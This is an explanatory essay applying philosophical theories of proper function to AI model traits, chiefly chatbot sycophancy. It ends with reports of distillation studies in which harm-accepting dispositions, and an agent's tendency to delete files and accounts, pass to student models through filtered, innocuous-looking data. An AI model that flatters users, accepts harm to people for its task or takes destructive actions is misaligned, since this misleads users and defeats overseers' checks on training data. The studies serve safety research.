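# Can copying and market selection give AI model traits functions that no developer intended?

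## What must be true of a trait for it to have a proper function?

Philosophers of biology use the term "proper function" for what a trait is supposed to do, as determined by its history. The proper function of a heart is to pump blood, and a diseased heart that cannot pump still has that function but fails to perform it. On the etiological theory of functions, also known as the selected effects theory, a trait's function is an effect that earlier instances of the trait had and that explains why the trait is there now. Nobody needs to have planned it. AI models are an awkward case for this theory. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users, although its developer never wanted flattery and may have tried to train it out. People prefer the versions that flatter, so those versions do well and the developer builds later versions from them. Could flattering people then be the trait's proper function,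 as pumping blood is the heart's?

Agreeableness is a model's tendency to side with, praise or validate the user. It becomes sycophancy when it makes the model less accurate or its advice worse. Deciding whether agreeableness could have a proper function requires a fairly exact statement of the theory, because under the loose version ("it's there because it works") far too many traits would have one.

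### Existing because of an effect

The loose version is close to what the philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973. On his account, the function of X is Z when X is there because it does Z, and Z is a consequence of X's being there. He mainly wanted to distinguish functions from accidents. A heart regularly pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, and the noise is even useful, since doctors listen to it. But pumping is the heart's function because it explains why animals have hearts, and the noise plays no part in that explanation.

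Wright meant the formula to cover artifacts as well as organs. If a carmaker puts a switch on the dashboard to work the windscreen washers, the switch has that function even in a car where a worker forgot to connect the wire. For an artifact, the "because" in the formula refers to a designer who pictured the effect and made the thing to get it, while for an organ such as the heart it refers to ancestors whose hearts pumped and who therefore lived to leave offspring with hearts.

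Not everyone accepts that ancestry can give a trait a function without a designer. According to Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) in *Millikan and Her Critics*, Robert Cummins argued against Wright that only artifacts have functions in the purposive sense. The worry is that it is unclear what it could mean for an object to be supposed to do something if nobody made it for that. An AI model is an artifact, so even Cummins could grant it the functions its developer intended. The flattering chatbot is a harder case, because the developer wanted something else and the flattery's function would have to come from ancestry.

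Wright's formula is also too broad. Rain fills the rivers, the rivers run to the sea, and the sea evaporates and produces rain again. Each stage is there partly because of what earlier stages did, yet the rain has no purpose. Ruth Millikan's 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, which contains the most detailed version of the etiological theory, excludes such cases by also requiring that the thing belong to a line of copies and that some process of selection have favoured that line. *Populations of Neurons and Rocks* (Roloff 2023) gives Millikan's definitions in full. Each clause in them excludes something that the others would allow.

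Millikan's definition also suits a question about AI better than its main rivals do. Karen Neander's influential 1991 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), ties function to an organism's inclusive fitness and to the selection of its genotype. A language model has no genotype, so its traits could not have functions under that definition. Millikan explains in *Biofunctions* that she wanted to show what body organs, tools, words, customs and animal signals have in common, and that she used "biological" in her book's title in a broad sense.

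In *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), Millikan offers the definition as a theoretical one, like a chemist's definition of water as H2O. It is meant to pick out what underlies the various cases in which people speak of purposes, rather than to report what they ordinarily mean by "function". This is a reply to a sceptic who objects that anyone can stipulate a definition wide enough to include chatbots. It also means that ordinary usage matters little to whether a model's flattery has a function, both when the phrase "flattery function" sounds strange and when people talk loosely about what a model "is trying to do".

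### What counts as a copy

Millikan calls copying "reproduction", which she defines more strictly than everyday usage does. One thing is a reproduction of another only in some particular respect. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a set of lecture notes on her book, distinguishes three conditions. The original and the copy must have a property in common, a law must explain why they share it, so that the sharing is not due to chance, and the copy's property must depend causally on the original's. Roloff explains this dependence counterfactually, meaning that if the original had been different in that respect, the copy would have been different accordingly.

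A photocopy is a reproduction of the original with respect to the marks on its front. The marks on the two sheets match, the workings of the machine explain why, and different marks on the original would have produced different marks on the copy. The machine doesn't copy the paper's thickness or a scribble on the back, so the photocopy is not a reproduction in those respects, even if the two sheets happen to be equally thick.

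A person's left arm resembles the parents' left arms, but Roloff uses Millikan's own example to show that it isn't a reproduction of them. If both parents had lost their left arms in childhood, the child would still have been born with two arms. The resemblance has a lawful explanation, but it doesn't depend on the parents' arms. Similarly, two screwdrivers from the same production line are copies of a prototype and not of each other, so bending one doesn't change the next. Two chatbots that flatter in the same way could be related like this too, if both learned to flatter from the same sort of human writing.

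Millikan calls groups of things related by copying "reproductively established families", and she distinguishes two kinds. Members of a first-order family share a property that was copied, directly or through other copies, from the same model or models. Genes are the standard example. A woman's genes and her brother's belong to one family because both are copies of their parents' genes, even though neither set is a copy of the other.

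Hearts cannot form a family in that way, for the same reason that arms cannot. They form a higher-order family, whose members are produced by members of an earlier family. Genes build hearts, and one of the genes' own proper functions is to build hearts that pump, so the hearts they build belong to one family. Millikan requires only that the production go in approximately the usual way, so that a malformed heart still belongs to the family.

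A model's disposition to flatter could belong to either kind of family. If making the earlier model less flattering would have made the later one less flattering, then the disposition itself is copied, like the marks on the page. If the disposition instead grows out of something else that is copied, it is more like a heart, and whatever produces it must also already have the proper function of producing it. This second route is harder to establish for a trait that no developer wanted.

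### The conditions for a direct proper function

Membership of a family is not enough to give a trait a proper function. The Earth's position and speed this year depend on its position and speed last year, and if its position had been different then, it would be different now. By Millikan's standard the orbit therefore reproduces itself, as she pointed out, but nobody thinks it has a function.

So she adds conditions about success. Take some item that belongs to a reproductively established family and has the family's character C (for a heart, a certain structure). It has an effect F as a direct proper function when all of the following hold:

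1. Some of its ancestors performed F.
2. C correlated positively with F across a set of items that included those ancestors and also things without C, and it did so partly because having C directly caused the ancestors to perform F.
3. That correlation figures in a legitimate explanation of why the present item exists, either because it led directly to the making of this item or because it explains why the family spread.

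For hearts, this means that those with structure C pumped blood more often than those without it, and that the genes for C multiplied as a result. The correlation can be far from perfect. For example, a mating display has the function of attracting a mate even though many displays fail to attract one.

The clause about things without C is the easiest to skip, but a correlation requires it. F must be more likely given C than given the absence of C, and if everything in the set has C, there is nothing to compare. Millikan says that a correlation needs negative instances as well as positive ones, and she glosses this as selection over actual competitors, so imaginary competitors don't count. This requirement also rules out the orbit, which was never selected over another orbit that the Earth might have had.

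If every version of the chatbot ever built had flattered users to the same degree, and users adored it, their affection might explain the developer's income. It would not explain why the versions in use flatter rather than not, because there would never have been a less flattering version for them to outcompete. The flattery would therefore have no proper function. A trait that has become universal has a better claim to one if exceptions keep appearing, since, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, selection continues on a trait that the whole population has for as long as it removes new harmful mutations. Millikan's definition does not fully specify which items belong in the comparison set, beyond the ancestors and some things without C. For AI models, the result could depend a good deal on whether the set includes rival companies' products, earlier versions, or candidates that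 were never released.

Besides direct functions, there are derived functions, which a thing gets from the device that produced it. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* gives the example of a honeybee's dance, which can have the function of sending other bees southeast even if no bee has danced that dance before.

### Selection for and selection of

The causal part of the second condition needs more explanation because traits can spread together. Hearts that pumped well also thumped, so thumping spread through the animal kingdom exactly as fast as pumping did. Counting copies therefore can't show which of the two caused hearts to spread.

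In 1984, Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection of" and "selection for", and used a child's toy to explain the difference. There is selection for a property only if the property itself caused the outcome. *From Toys to Games* describes the toy as a set of platforms with holes in them, wide at the top and narrow at the base, with balls of different sizes and colours inside. When a child shakes it, the small balls drop to the bottom and the large ones stay up. If all the smallest balls are green, the bottom fills with green balls. There has then been selection *of* green balls but not selection *for* being green, because the holes let balls through according to size, and a small red ball would also have dropped.

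In organisms, two traits are often physically linked, as when a single gene affects both. *From Toys to Games* points out that linked traits can follow the same evolutionary path even though only one of them made any difference to survival. On this account, the other trait has no proper function, however widespread it becomes. Flattery in chatbots could easily be such a trait. Suppose the flattering version of a chatbot was also faster, and people chose it for its speed. Flattering models would multiply and users would be seen to prefer them, but the flattery would have no proper function because it wasn't why people chose them.

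Sober also distinguished explaining why a trait is common in a population from explaining why a particular individual has it, which raises a problem for the third condition. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, illustrates the distinction with tigers. Suppose tigers once came in striped and plain varieties, and the plain ones starved because their prey could see them coming. Selection then explains why most tigers are striped. But according to Sober, it doesn't explain why any particular tiger is striped. That tiger is striped because its parents were, and the deaths of plain tigers elsewhere had nothing to do with it. If Sober is right, the failure of blunt chatbots might explain why most chatbots flatter without explaining why any given one does.

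Millikan has a reply, which she makes against a related argument of Cummins's, that an organism's genetic program explains why it has a trait and past selection does not. If a trait was selected for, it must have decided whether at least some ancestors that had it survived or reproduced, and without those ancestors the present animal would not exist. The genes are a cause too, but "[n]othing has a single cause", as Millikan puts it. The reply seems to work where the trait helped the item's own ancestors survive or reproduce. It works less well where selection only eliminated competitors elsewhere, and then Millikan has to rely on the other half of her third condition, which concerns only why the family spread. (Matthen has also argued against Sober's answer.) For a chatbot, the more persuasive history would be one in which a developer kept and built on a particular version because its flattery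 had pleased people.

### Having a function and failing at it

Proper functions allow for malfunction because they depend on an item's history. On Cummins's different notion, a part's function is whatever it contributes to a capacity of the system that an investigator wants to explain. In the water cycle, for example, clouds have the Cummins function of making rain. This notion is useful, and Millikan does not reject it, but a part cannot have a Cummins function that it is unable to perform. Millikan objects that people ascribe functions to things incapable of performing them all the time. A can opener that won't open a can however hard one forces it is still for opening cans. If history fixes the function, the item keeps it whatever its present condition, and a malfunction is the gap between what the item is for and what it does.

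Millikan openly accepts that if scattered molecules came together by chance into an exact double of a living person, the thing in its chest would pump blood, but pumping would not be its function, because it has no ancestors. Many people find this absurd. Millikan replies that the double is like fool's gold, which resembles the real thing in every outward respect but isn't it, and that in the actual world nothing so complicated arises without the right sort of history. Present organization is therefore a reliable sign of function, even though it isn't what gives a trait its function.

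It is doubtful how far that reassurance applies to a single trait of an AI model. A model can come out of its first training with a strong tendency to flatter when no earlier model had one. Roloff notes that on any selected effects theory, the first occurrence of a trait has no function of this kind unless it derives one from whatever produced it. So the first flattering chatbot and its hundredth descendant could behave identically, yet the flattery could have a proper function only in the descendant. Examining the model itself would not reveal the difference, so the evidence has to be about where the model came from.

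Philosophers call functions normative, usually meaning only that a thing can fall short of its function. In this sense, saying that a trait is "supposed to" do something doesn't recommend that it do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who base theories of mental content on functions treat these norms as descriptive, and may all agree that no "ought" follows from them without further premises. "Proper", in Millikan's usage, comes from the Latin *proprius*, "one's own". If a model's flattery turned out to have the proper function of pleasing users, that would be a fact about its past, and a developer could accept that fact and still remove the flattery.

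### From hearts to models

A chatbot runs on a language model, whose behavior depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training. The developer's software has the model produce output, scores the output against some target, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody writes code to make the model flatter. If it has a disposition to flatter, that disposition is in the weights, and the people who trained it may not know how it got there.

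New models can inherit from old ones in several ways. Fine-tuning continues training from an existing model's weights. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, or on the probabilities the teacher assigns to possible outputs. The student can come to resemble the teacher without receiving any of its weights. A lineage is a chain of models, each made partly from the one before by fine-tuning or distillation. Developers also reuse training recipes (the data, objectives and procedures). Two models that share a recipe may be alike because they were made the same way, as two screwdrivers are, even if neither was made from the other.

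Millikan's definition then comes down to three tests for any trait of such a model. A trait has to pass all three.

1. **Copying.** Does the later model have the trait because an earlier model had it, so that a change in the earlier one would have meant a change in the later one? (Justin Garson, who defends a broader selected effects theory, would accept a trait that merely lasted while others disappeared.)
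2. **Contrast.** Did variants with the trait and variants without it both exist, and did those with it fare better? Popularity alone doesn't meet this test, since a trait that every variant had could be as popular as one likes.
3. **Cause.** Did the trait's own effect make the difference? For agreeableness, the developer must have kept or copied the agreeable versions because their agreeableness pleased people, and not because of their speed, their price or anything else that happened to come with it.

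## Must a trait be copied, or is it enough that it was kept?

Suppose a developer trains five versions of a chatbot, tries them on users, keeps the one that flatters most and deletes the other four. Flattery helped that version survive, but nobody has built anything from it yet, so if a function requires copying, the flattery doesn't seem to have one. Justin Garson thinks this requirement is too strict. On his theory, a trait can get a function by helping its bearer outlast the alternatives, even if nothing is ever copied.

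### Synapses that outlast their rivals

Garson (2016), in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, defines a trait's function as whatever the trait did, within a population, that led it to leave more copies than other variants (differential reproduction) or to last while others disappeared (differential retention).

His main example is the synapse, the connection between a nerve cell and its target. In a newborn rat, several nerve cells connect to each muscle fibre, but two weeks later only one does. The connections compete for a single place, and the others disappear because one stays. Synapses don't have offspring, so under Millikan's definition the remaining one has no direct proper function.

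Experiments on kittens in the 1960s provide a second case. If a kitten has one eye covered from birth, most neurons in its visual cortex come to respond only to the open eye, and they stay that way after the patch comes off. The synapses serving the open eye must have displaced the others, because disuse alone can't explain why a kitten with both eyes covered keeps the normal mixture of responses. A scientist could explain why a neuron now connects only to the open eye's pathway by saying that those synapses carry visual information. Garson thinks this explains why the synapses are there in the same way that pumping explains why hearts are there.

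Philosophers accept the traditional theory because it separates functions from lucky accidents, explains why a trait is there, and allows for malfunction. Garson argues that a history of retention does all of this equally well, so the copying requirement adds nothing. He says his predecessors assumed the requirement without ever convincingly defending it.

Millikan's theory can still give the synapse a function indirectly. The brain has an evolved mechanism for keeping useful connections, and the connections it keeps can derive functions from that mechanism. Roloff prefers this account. Garson accepts that derived functions exist but sees no reason why new brain functions must arise indirectly.

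Garson doesn't count every kind of strengthening as selection, however. Under Hebb's rule, a connection between two neurons grows stronger when one frequently activates the other. If no other connection loses out, he says, there has been no selection and the connection gets no new function.

### Rocks on a beach

Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, so they have been differentially retained. Yet nobody thinks that a rock's hardness is *for* resisting erosion, or that a rock that wears away has malfunctioned. The liberality objection is that the theory attributes functions to far too many things.

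Garson first answered that selection happens within a population, whose members affect one another's chances of lasting, and that scattered rocks don't form one. The philosopher Karen Neander replied that rocks in a pile do affect one another's chances, since the waves grind them together and the harder ones wear down the softer.

So Garson added a measure called linkage, the number of pairs in a group that affect each other divided by the number of possible pairs. In a pyramid of ten rocks, where each rock affects only the ones it touches, 18 of the 45 possible pairs interact, so the score is 0.4. Synapses competing for one muscle fibre score close to 1. But Roloff pointed out that three rocks that all touch one another also score 1. Brandon Conley gave a similar example of rocks shaken in a container until they all collide, and Peter Schulte gave one of a rockfall.

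Schulte also suggested a fix, which is to require that the members of a population compete. One thing competes with another if the same behavior raises its own chances and lowers the other's. A hard rock that grinds down a soft one isn't competing with it, because the grinding doesn't raise the hard rock's chances and even wears it down a little.

In 2024 Garson adopted this idea but modified it, because he thought Schulte's definition was still too broad. An animal that fouls a pool while drinking helps itself and harms others, but it isn't competing with them. Two mice running for the same food pellet are competing, because only one can have it. On the revised theory, a population consists of individuals of the same type that affect one another's prospects through their use of common resources. The effect can be helpful, as when animals cooperate to defend a water source. Rocks in a tumbler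 share no resource in this sense, so their hardness has no function.

Garson also denies that a copying requirement would have avoided the problem. He cites Kenneth Schaffner's imaginary machine that clones ball bearings. Smooth bearings happen to fall into its gaps more often, and the machine duplicates whatever falls in. Smoothness spreads by copying, but Schaffner thinks we wouldn't want to say it has a function. If he is right, Millikan's theory needs a restriction of this sort too.

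### How much the revision settles

The revision deals with the rocks. It does less about Roloff's objections, which predate it and which Garson does not take up.

Roloff asks what sets the limits of a population. Two synapses may compete in one animal's brain, but that animal also competes with other animals for food. The other animals' success affects how long its synapses last, so the synapses in their brains seem to belong to the population too. Some of those will have lasted longer than the winning synapse and some not as long, so it is no longer clear that the winner survived because of what it did. Garson's new condition that members be "of the same type" excludes predators and nutrients, which Roloff also mentions. It doesn't obviously exclude synapses in other animals, since they are of the same type and ultimately depend on the same food.

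Garson's best reply is probably one he gave in 2016, that the relevant population consists only of the synapses competing for the same target. That works when there is one obvious resource to compete for. When things compete for several resources at once, someone has to choose which resource matters. This is awkward for Garson, who wants functions to be facts that don't depend on an investigator's choices.

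The condition also raises a problem that Garson doesn't discuss. Pierrick Bourrat, another critic, reminded him of Richard Lewontin's example of two strains of bacteria that multiply at different rates in a test tube without affecting each other. Lewontin considered this natural selection. Garson says his theory preserves every function the traditional theory recognises, but strains that don't interact aren't a population by his definition. Whatever makes one strain multiply faster would therefore have no function, even though it has spread by copying.

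Roloff's other objection is that retention explains too little. It can only make a population smaller, so it can't explain how a trait spread. It also preserves whole individuals, with nearly all their properties, so he argues that it explains why a particular thing is still around but not why that thing has one trait rather than another.

This seems half right. Garson holds that a statement about function explains why a trait is present in a population at all, and he doubts that selection ever explains why a particular individual has it. Retention can partly explain a trait's presence in a population. If five of ten chatbots flatter and the developer deletes the other five, the share that flatter rises from half to all, and the deletions explain the rise. But retention can't explain the traits of anything made afterwards, and functions are interesting in biology largely because they explain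 such traits. Roloff grants that retention may have enough explanatory power to justify functions of a marginal kind. Garson has shown that the copying requirement needs a defence, but a function based on retention alone is weaker than the function of a heart.

### A release candidate and its deleted siblings

The five chatbots fit Garson's theory fairly well. They are of the same type and compete for one place in the company's product. The company deletes four because it keeps the fifth, much as one synapse takes over a muscle fibre. If the survivor won because its flattery pleased people, pleasing people is a function of its flattery. Applying the theory to chatbots extends it, since Garson presented it in 2016 as an account of biological functions and not of artifacts. But its definition doesn't mention living things.

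The result would be different if the developer had set a pass mark and intended to keep every version that reached it. One version's success would then not have affected another's chances, unless the versions also competed for something like computing power. Without such competition, they would be like the scattered rocks, and the flattery would have no function even if only flattering versions passed.

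Roloff's objections also apply here. The surviving chatbot also competes with other companies' chatbots for users, and it isn't clear whether they belong to the population. The developer kept the whole model, including its speed, its tone and its mistakes. Deleting the other versions explains why a flattering chatbot is in service, but the chatbot flatters because of how it was trained, and training would have made it just as flattering if the developer had later deleted it. With only five versions that will differ in many other ways, it would also be hard to tell whether flattery was the reason for the choice.

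This case may also involve copying. A company deploys a chatbot by loading its weights onto many machines, and each set of weights is a reproduction of the original in Millikan's sense. If each running copy counts as a separate thing, the flattering version left many copies and its siblings left none, so under Millikan's theory the copies' flattery might also have a function. If the chatbot counts as one thing however many machines run it, the company has merely kept it. People usually talk about a chatbot as one thing, but neither theory specifies which way of counting is correct.

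### Behaviours strengthened during training

Selection might also take place within a single training run, before there are finished models to choose between. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that training is a form of artificial selection, because weight configurations that reduce the model's errors are more likely to remain, just as traits that increase fitness are more likely to persist. On their view, a configuration's function depends on its role in reducing error. They want to show that language models could satisfy theories that base mental representation on functions.

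They concede that mutations are random, while training adjusts the weights in whichever direction reduces error. They think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes provide a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal pursuit of it.

They may be right about randomness, since neither Millikan's definition nor Garson's requires it. The absence of rivals is a more serious difference. Ordinary training keeps adjusting a single setting of the weights rather than trying out several complete settings and discarding the ones that do worse. A setting that keeps errors low may stay roughly where it is, but it hasn't outlasted any competitors. This is more like Hebb's rule than like competition between synapses, so Garson's theory gives little support to the claim that individual weights have functions.

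*Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2024) rejects all selected effects theories because it treats selection as a passive filter that only lets through or blocks traits organisms have already produced by their own work. That describes a developer's choice among finished chatbots but not training, which changes the model. If the criticism succeeds, it counts against Millikan's theory as much as Garson's, so it gives no reason to prefer either.

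Reinforcement learning is a better candidate. The model produces answers, software scores them, and the model becomes more likely to give answers like the high-scoring ones. The model has therefore tried real alternatives, and some have done better than others. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its replies to a question and answers plainly in the other 80%, and an update multiplies the weight on flattery by 1.5 and leaves the weight on plain answers alone. The probabilities must still add up to 100%, so flattery rises to about 27% and plain answers fall to about 73%, even though nobody penalised them.

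*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) contains a mathematical analysis in which this happens to good answers. Training strengthens a way of answering only if its advantage exceeds a certain threshold, and weakens it otherwise. A correct but specialised strategy can therefore become less likely while a more widely useful one becomes more likely. Probability may not be a "common resource" in Garson's sense, since it isn't used up as food is. But the model can give only one reply at a time, and in that respect the possible replies are like synapses competing for a muscle fibre.

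The mathematics of selection also turns out to fit. In biology, the Price equation describes how the average level of a trait changes. If variants pass the trait on unchanged, the equation is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the amount of the trait that a variant has, w is its success and w̄ is the average success. The covariance is positive when variants with more of the trait tend to do better. For the flattering model it is 0.08 and the average success is 1.1, which gives the rise of about 7 percentage points.

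*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies this equation to reinforcement learning. One experiment used a very simple artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. The reward depended on a hidden measure of an action's quality. The researchers constructed a trait that correlated with quality but did not appear in the reward function. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and rarer when it was negative.

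In that experiment, the trait didn't contribute to the reward. It became more common because it tended to occur in actions that were rewarded for another reason, like the green balls in Sober's toy. The Price equation treats such a linked trait the same as one that is selected for, because a trait can covary with reward without causing it. So a trait's spread during training can fit the equation perfectly even if the trait has no function.

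In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make traits more common, and test it on a range of models and training setups. They argue that measurement gives researchers common ground for testing claims about training that have so far been mostly qualitative. A forum post, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore when training should produce models that explicitly seek reward, on assumptions its author calls possibly unrealistic. The resulting equation resembles the one biologists use for variants that grow or shrink according to their relative success. These equations track how common a trait is, and they would look the same whether the trait was copied or merely kept.

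For behaviours, the difference between being copied and being kept may not matter much. Philosophers have long discussed a similar case, in which an animal tries various actions, gets food for pressing a lever and then presses it more often. Millikan accepts that this creates new functions, because she regards each press as a copy of earlier presses. Garson thinks it may be better described as one disposition outlasting others, but on his theory that also creates functions. A reply that a model gives because training rewarded similar replies can be described in either way. So if training rewarded flattery itself, flattery could have a function on both theories by the end of the model's first training run, although Millikan's would assign the function to the replies and Garson's to the disposition behind them.

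### Where the choice of theory matters

The choice matters most when a model has stayed in service while its competitors disappeared, and nobody has built another model from it. If its flattery kept it in service, the flattery can have a function under Garson's theory, provided that the model and its competitors formed a population. Millikan's theory requires copying, whether in training or when weights are loaded onto machines.

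When one model passes a trait on to another, the dispute matters little, because Garson's definition also covers differential reproduction. His theory doesn't help when a new model resembles an old one only because the developer used the same recipe. The old model's survival can explain why that model is still there, but not a trait that the new model got from somewhere else.

Under both theories, a trait can fail to perform its function, because its function depends on its history. It can also have conflicting functions. Harriet Fagerberg has objected to this consequence of Garson's theory, and Garson replies that the traditional theory shares it, because selection on individuals and selection on groups can favour opposite effects. Both theories also require that the chatbot's flattery be the reason the developer copies the chatbot or leaves it running.

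## Does distillation copy a teacher model's traits?

A chatbot distilled from a flattering one may flatter people too, but that alone doesn't show copying, because both models also learned from human writing, which contains plenty of flattery. By Millikan's standard, the student copied the trait only if a less flattering teacher would have produced a less flattering student. Since 2025, researchers have tested for this kind of dependence in several other traits. The student often ends up with the teacher's trait, even when the training data never shows it.

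### How distillation works

The developer first gives the teacher a large set of prompts and collects its answers. It filters out wrong answers, badly formatted ones and any that show something the student shouldn't learn, then trains the student to match the rest.

Usually the student matches the text, a form of distillation that *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes as widely adopted. The student receives a prompt and the start of the teacher's answer, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training then raises the probability of the token that the teacher actually wrote. In other words, it reduces the loss

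L = −Σ log S(next token | prompt, answer so far)

where S is the student's probability and the sum runs over every token of every answer.

A developer who can see the teacher's probabilities can have the student match those instead. The loss is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, as in *Teach Me to Trick* (2025):

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ T(y) log [T(y) / S(y)]

y ranges over the possible next tokens, and T and S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give them. The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Since the teacher's text is sampled from its probabilities, both methods have the same target if there is enough text. They can still differ in practice, and *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) treats them as separate channels through which a hidden property of the teacher might reach the student.

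The student can also write the answers itself while the teacher only scores them. Training then reduces the reverse divergence:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ S(y) log [S(y) / T(y)]

In one form of distillation, the teacher scores text that the student writes, and training penalises the student for text to which the teacher assigns low probability. If the student never flatters, the teacher has no flattery to score, so this method is better suited to adjusting the student's existing habits than to introducing new ones.

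Suppose a user insists on a mistaken claim, and the student begins its reply with "You're right" with probability 0.5. For simplicity, treat all other openings as a single alternative. If the teacher's probability is 0.7, the divergence is

0.7 × log(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 × log(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.08

and the student can reduce it by agreeing more often. If the teacher's probability is 0.2, the divergence is about 0.19, and the student can reduce it by agreeing less often. A model computes its probabilities from raw scores, and training changes the score for "You're right" in proportion to T − S, which is +0.2 with one teacher and −0.3 with the other. With a step size of 1, a single step takes the student to about 0.55 or 0.43, and further steps bring it closer to 0.7 or 0.2. The reverse divergence pushes in the same directions.

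This meets Millikan's conditions for reproduction. The student acquires the teacher's tendency, the training rule explains why, and if the teacher's tendency had been different, the student's would have differed in the same way. But this is an easy case, because the training prompts elicit flattery. A developer who disliked flattery would filter those answers out, so it matters whether a trait can also pass through answers that don't display it.

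### Opposite teachers, identical questions

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) varied the teacher's disposition and kept almost everything else fixed, which is the comparison Millikan's definition requires. They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on the same 22 scenarios, each ending in a decision. One version learned to accept a risk of harm to people for the sake of its task, and the other learned to avoid it. On ManagerBench, a test in which an agent must choose between its objective and people's safety, the harm-accepting version avoided harm 24.9% of the time and the harm-avoiding version 56.3%, compared with 50.6% for the original model. Their general ability and their refusal of harmful requests did not change significantly.

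The teachers next answered science and mathematics questions unrelated to safety. Tang and Yen kept only the questions that every teacher had answered correctly at least once, and took one correct answer per question from each teacher. The training sets therefore covered the same questions and contained no harmful requests or refusals. A developer reading them would have had little reason to prefer one set to another.

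Three smaller models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B and Mistral's Ministral-8B, learned from these answers. They generally got better at such questions, as intended, but their choices on ManagerBench also moved towards those of their teacher. The gap in harm avoidance between students of the two opposite teachers was 27.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.5 for Granite. Students of the original teacher scored in between.

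| Student and method | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the teacher's answers | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, trained on the teacher's answers | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, teacher only scores | 28.4% | 35.5% | 35.8% |
| Granite-4.1-8B, teacher only scores | 33.4% | 39.5% | 42.5% |

Alibaba made both Qwen2.5-7B and the teacher, so Granite provides the better evidence that a disposition can cross from one model family to another.

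The lower half of the table comes from a test in which the students wrote their own answers to 6,943 knowledge questions and the teacher only scored them, so the students never saw any text their teacher wrote. The gaps shrank to about 7 and 9 points but remained statistically significant. For Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all of the gap came from the harm-accepting teacher.

Tang and Yen also looked for the parts of the text that transmitted the disposition. They identified "divergence tokens", where the other teacher would have chosen a different next token. These made up only about 2% of the answers and were often ordinary words. For example, "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, and never in the other teacher's. When training skipped these tokens, the gap fell to 19.6 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 9.5 for Granite. Skipping the same number of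 randomly chosen tokens didn't have this effect. Divergence tokens therefore account for a good part of the effect, but not all of it. Paraphrasing didn't remove the effect. When each of the three small models rewrote the answers, the harm-avoiding teacher still produced the more harm-avoiding student in every combination of rewriter and student.

The results were weaker with a second pair of teachers, made from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. Ministral-8B again followed its teachers, but with smaller gaps. Qwen2.5-7B did so only partly, and the Granite students hardly differed from one another. Tang and Yen did not isolate the cause. Greater similarity between the Mistral teachers probably does not fully explain the weaker results, since their harm avoidance differed by about 27 points, compared with 31 for the Qwen teachers. Transfer across families evidently depends on the combination of teacher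 and student.

Even where transfer worked, it was fairly specific. The students' compliance with openly harmful requests did not vary consistently with their teacher. Harm-avoiding students also became less willing to take the practical option when only property was at risk, so part of what they learned may have been general caution.

Training a student after distillation might reduce a copied trait such as flattery without removing it entirely. Tang and Yen tested this with harm acceptance, using preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The students then avoided harm more often, but those taught by the harm-accepting teacher still scored lower than those taught by the original teacher, by about 13 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 7 for Granite.

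### Preferences passed on through numbers

The idea that unrelated data can carry a trait comes from *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. The researchers instructed a model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and filtered out everything except correctly formatted numbers. A fresh copy of the original model, trained on what remained, named the owl as its favourite animal much more often. Preferences for other animals and for trees also transferred, as did a broad tendency to give harmful or malicious answers. Code and step-by-step mathematical reasoning carried traits too. Neither other language models nor the researchers who read through examples could reliably detect the traits in the data.

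However, training on numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did influence each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same starting point. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem which fits this pattern. If teacher and student share initial weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher.

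Differences in the training data may explain why this result seems to conflict with the imprinting study, in which Granite learned from a Qwen teacher. Number sequences seem to carry patterns specific to a particular model, whereas different models may share many of the patterns in ordinary sentences. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Aden-Ali and colleagues in which ordinary-language text passed a trait between different kinds of model.

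Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, found a similar effect in agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. They trained a teacher to delete files and accounts, had it write plans for harmless tasks, and trained a student only on the plans that didn't mention deletion. The student still chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of ambiguous tasks, compared with 1.2% for the model before distillation.

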